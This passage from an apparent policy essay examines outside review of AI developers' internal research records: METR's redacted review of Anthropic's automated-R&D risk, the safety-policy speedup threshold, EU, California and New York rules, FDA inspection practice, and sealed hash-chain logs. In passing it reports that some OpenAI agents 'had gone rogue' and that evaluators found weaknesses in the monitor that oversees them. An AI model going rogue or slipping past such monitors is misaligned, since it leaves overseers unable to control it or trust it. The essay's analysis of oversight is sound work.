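so *m* = 3. Cotra's own range for *m* is 2 to 3. But finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the second hasn't sped up, then

*m* = √(speedup in researchers' work)

and the researchers' work must have sped up by *m*², or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises this to perhaps 10, because the easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Each step is reasonable, but a small change in the first assumption makes a big difference after the squaring. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that might have replaced the first step with a measurement.

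(Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, put their own speedup at about 12 times on average. The agreement looks impressive, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence.)

The review had limits besides redaction. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. This is arguably worse than a redaction because no outsider has the answer, even in confidence. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions.

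### Two versions of the August report

METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report is a smaller case, but it shows more clearly why access is useful. Brinsa reports that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

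The difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly matter if two weren't also a line in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026. The company meets the threshold when

- it observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and
- the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

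METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This doesn't contradict the August report, since the policy also counts an expected speedup. However, the expectation presumably rests partly on internal forecasts, and METR wasn't free to describe the forecasts it saw.

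Reviewers can sometimes find weaknesses without private data. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to make redactions, but used neither right. None of these reviewers, however, could have calculated 1.97 from the public version of the August report.

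### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

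Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne points out that a good reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a reason to keep it from a committee that reads it in private. That seems right. If the worry is that rivals will learn from the report, what matters is whether the committee can keep it secret, and Anthropic doesn't discuss that in its letter. Mowshowitz makes a similar suggestion for the United States, where Congress could subpoena the company, which would at least settle who decides on disclosure.

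### What the laws require

METR gained access because Anthropic agreed to it. The rules that come closest to requiring such access are the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 of 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which starts to apply on January 1, 2027. These rules treat customer products quite differently from a company's internal research.

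| Rule | Duties about a released product | Duties about internal research | Research exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months. Providers of general-purpose models document how they trained and tested them. | Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks from development as well as from use. | Research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except real-world testing. Also models built and used solely for scientific research. |
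| EU code of practice | The developer sends regulators a safety report and keeps supporting documents for at least ten years. | The documents cover the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, not every experiment behind it. | As in the Act |
| SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. | The framework covers catastrophic risk from internal use. The state gets summaries of the company's assessments, normally every three months. | No general exemption |
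| RAISE Act | Much like SB 53, but with 72 hours to report a safety incident where California allows 15 days. | Much like SB 53 | Academic research at accredited universities |

The EU's logging duty sounds like the closest match to the logs in autoresearch, but it applies to uses such as screening job applicants. A research agent that edits training code isn't on the list of high-risk uses. (The duty was due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it.)

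The Act is less clear about a powerful model that does research inside a company for months before anyone else can use it. Article 2(8) exempts development work before release. The Act's introductory text, which guides interpretation, says that the duties on general-purpose models shouldn't apply, under certain conditions, to a model used purely for internal processes. But it also says that models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with the most computing power, should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a company and a regulator could each cite the Act in their favor. Where the duties do apply, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary, and it has had powers to enforce this since August 2026.

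SB 53 is the clearest about internal use. It requires a company to describe how it manages the risk that one of its own models gets around oversight. But the company has to give officials only a summary of whatever assessments it makes, and the law gives them no right to read the records of the runs behind that summary. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

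The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have imposed a stronger duty by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. The state later amended the law to follow California's more closely. Even the first version covered tests of the model's safety and not the research that produced the model.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

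In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the laboratories, and that disclosing particular risks and incidents isn't enough. Three days later, the company asked for national requirements. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reports that the request came after some of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue, and that the company cited the concern that AI could accelerate its own development. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the company asked for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model must pass before release.

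OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from later that month, also proposes common measurements across countries. These would help a lot, because each company chose its own measure, and Anthropic's factor of two can't be compared with OpenAI's count of agent workdays. Mandatory tracking of progress toward self-improving AI would give the public the same figures from every developer. But nobody could check a figure unless the law also gave somebody access to the records that produced it, so the request for independent assessment matters more than the request for numbers.

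### How inspectors get into a drug laboratory

A drug-safety laboratory has much less say over its inspectors. US rules on good laboratory practice require it to let FDA staff inspect its premises at reasonable times, examine a study's records and specimens, and copy the records. If it refuses, the agency won't consider the study in support of an application to sell the product.

Federal law forbids FDA inspectors to reveal trade secrets they learn on the job, so a drug company's rivals and the public usually don't see the raw records either. In that respect, METR's readers are no worse off than a patient who takes an approved drug. But Anthropic had more control over METR's inspection than a drug laboratory has over the FDA's. Anthropic could turn down METR's requests and drop a planned check midway, whereas a laboratory that did the same would risk having the FDA reject its study.

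The FDA's rules also exempt the quality assurance unit's own notes on the problems it found from routine inspection. This exemption lets the unit write frankly. A similar one may be worth having for AI developers, because staff who expect a regulator to read every internal criticism may stop writing criticisms down.

### Should more people see the evidence?

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competing companies find it hard to share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly through publication. Scientists outside the industry would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain little from faster development, so they may weigh the evidence differently. Publication also lets readers judge the evaluator. If METR published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether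 its investigation had been good or merely lenient with the developer.

METR's own account gives a further reason to let more people see the redacted evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Additional readers are most useful when evidence is ambiguous. They could at least argue about the same figures, though they might not agree. CSET's workshop concluded that new data may fail to settle the dispute over automated research, because the experts start from different assumptions about how the research works.

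The first argument against publishing the records is that they contain trade secrets. If a record describes a training method that cuts costs by a tenth, anyone who reads it can make the same saving. Anthropic adds that publication would speed up its rivals, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one if the danger is that AI development is going too fast. But the same redaction protects both safety and commercial interests, so a reader can't tell which one justified it. An independent reviewer could reduce that doubt by checking each redaction against its stated reason, without making the secret public.

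Sharing records also creates a security risk, because attackers can target every outsider that holds a copy. A developer that shares its records widely depends on the holder with the weakest security. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

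Of the reasons for withholding records, the risk of misuse applies to the fewest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. That is plausibly true of a log in which an agent tests a cyberattack, but probably not of a count of discarded runs or most training settings. The risk of misuse can therefore justify withholding particular files, but not the whole research record.

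### Between full publication and nothing

Reading on site reduces the security problem, since the records stay on the developer's machines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which Anthropic supplies the evaluators' equipment and workspace. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An outsider on site can also test a system, not just read about it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, so such arrangements should probably include a return visit to check fixes.

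Summary statistics reveal the least and are the easiest for a developer to share. OpenAI's November update on research acceleration covers how much the company's staff use agents, how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run, and the company's score on its own version of the capabilities index. Such figures can show a trend, but relying on a single one is risky. In METR's table, reasonable choices of method give values from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that picks the method after seeing the results can choose which value to report. The company needs to fix the definition beforehand, and an outsider with access to the underlying data should occasionally recalculate the figure.

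A sealed log lets the developer delay disclosure. The developer keeps the log as a hash chain and gives outsiders only the latest hash. If the log becomes public in two years, when the trade secrets in it have lost most of their value, anyone can confirm that the developer hasn't rewritten it since. Regulators could also open it early after an accident.

Sealing short entries takes some care. Suppose that an entry contains only the number 1.97. A rival who has its fingerprint can compute the fingerprints of every number from 0.01 to 9.99 and will find the match in at most 999 tries. The developer should therefore seal

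*H*(*r*, *e*)

where *H* is the hash function, *e* is the entry and *r* is a long random string that stays secret until the log is opened. With a random string of 128 bits, the rival would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings for each number, which is out of reach.

Outsiders can't read sealed records until they are opened, and a seal can't prove that the developer included everything. The three forms work better together. The developer could publish a few agreed figures every quarter and seal the full logs as its agents produce them. An on-site evaluator would choose some sealed entries at random, read them in full, and compare the logged total with the computing bill. Rivals would learn very little from this. But the evaluator must be able to insist on seeing the entries it picks, and Anthropic could have refused this under the terms METR had in 2026.
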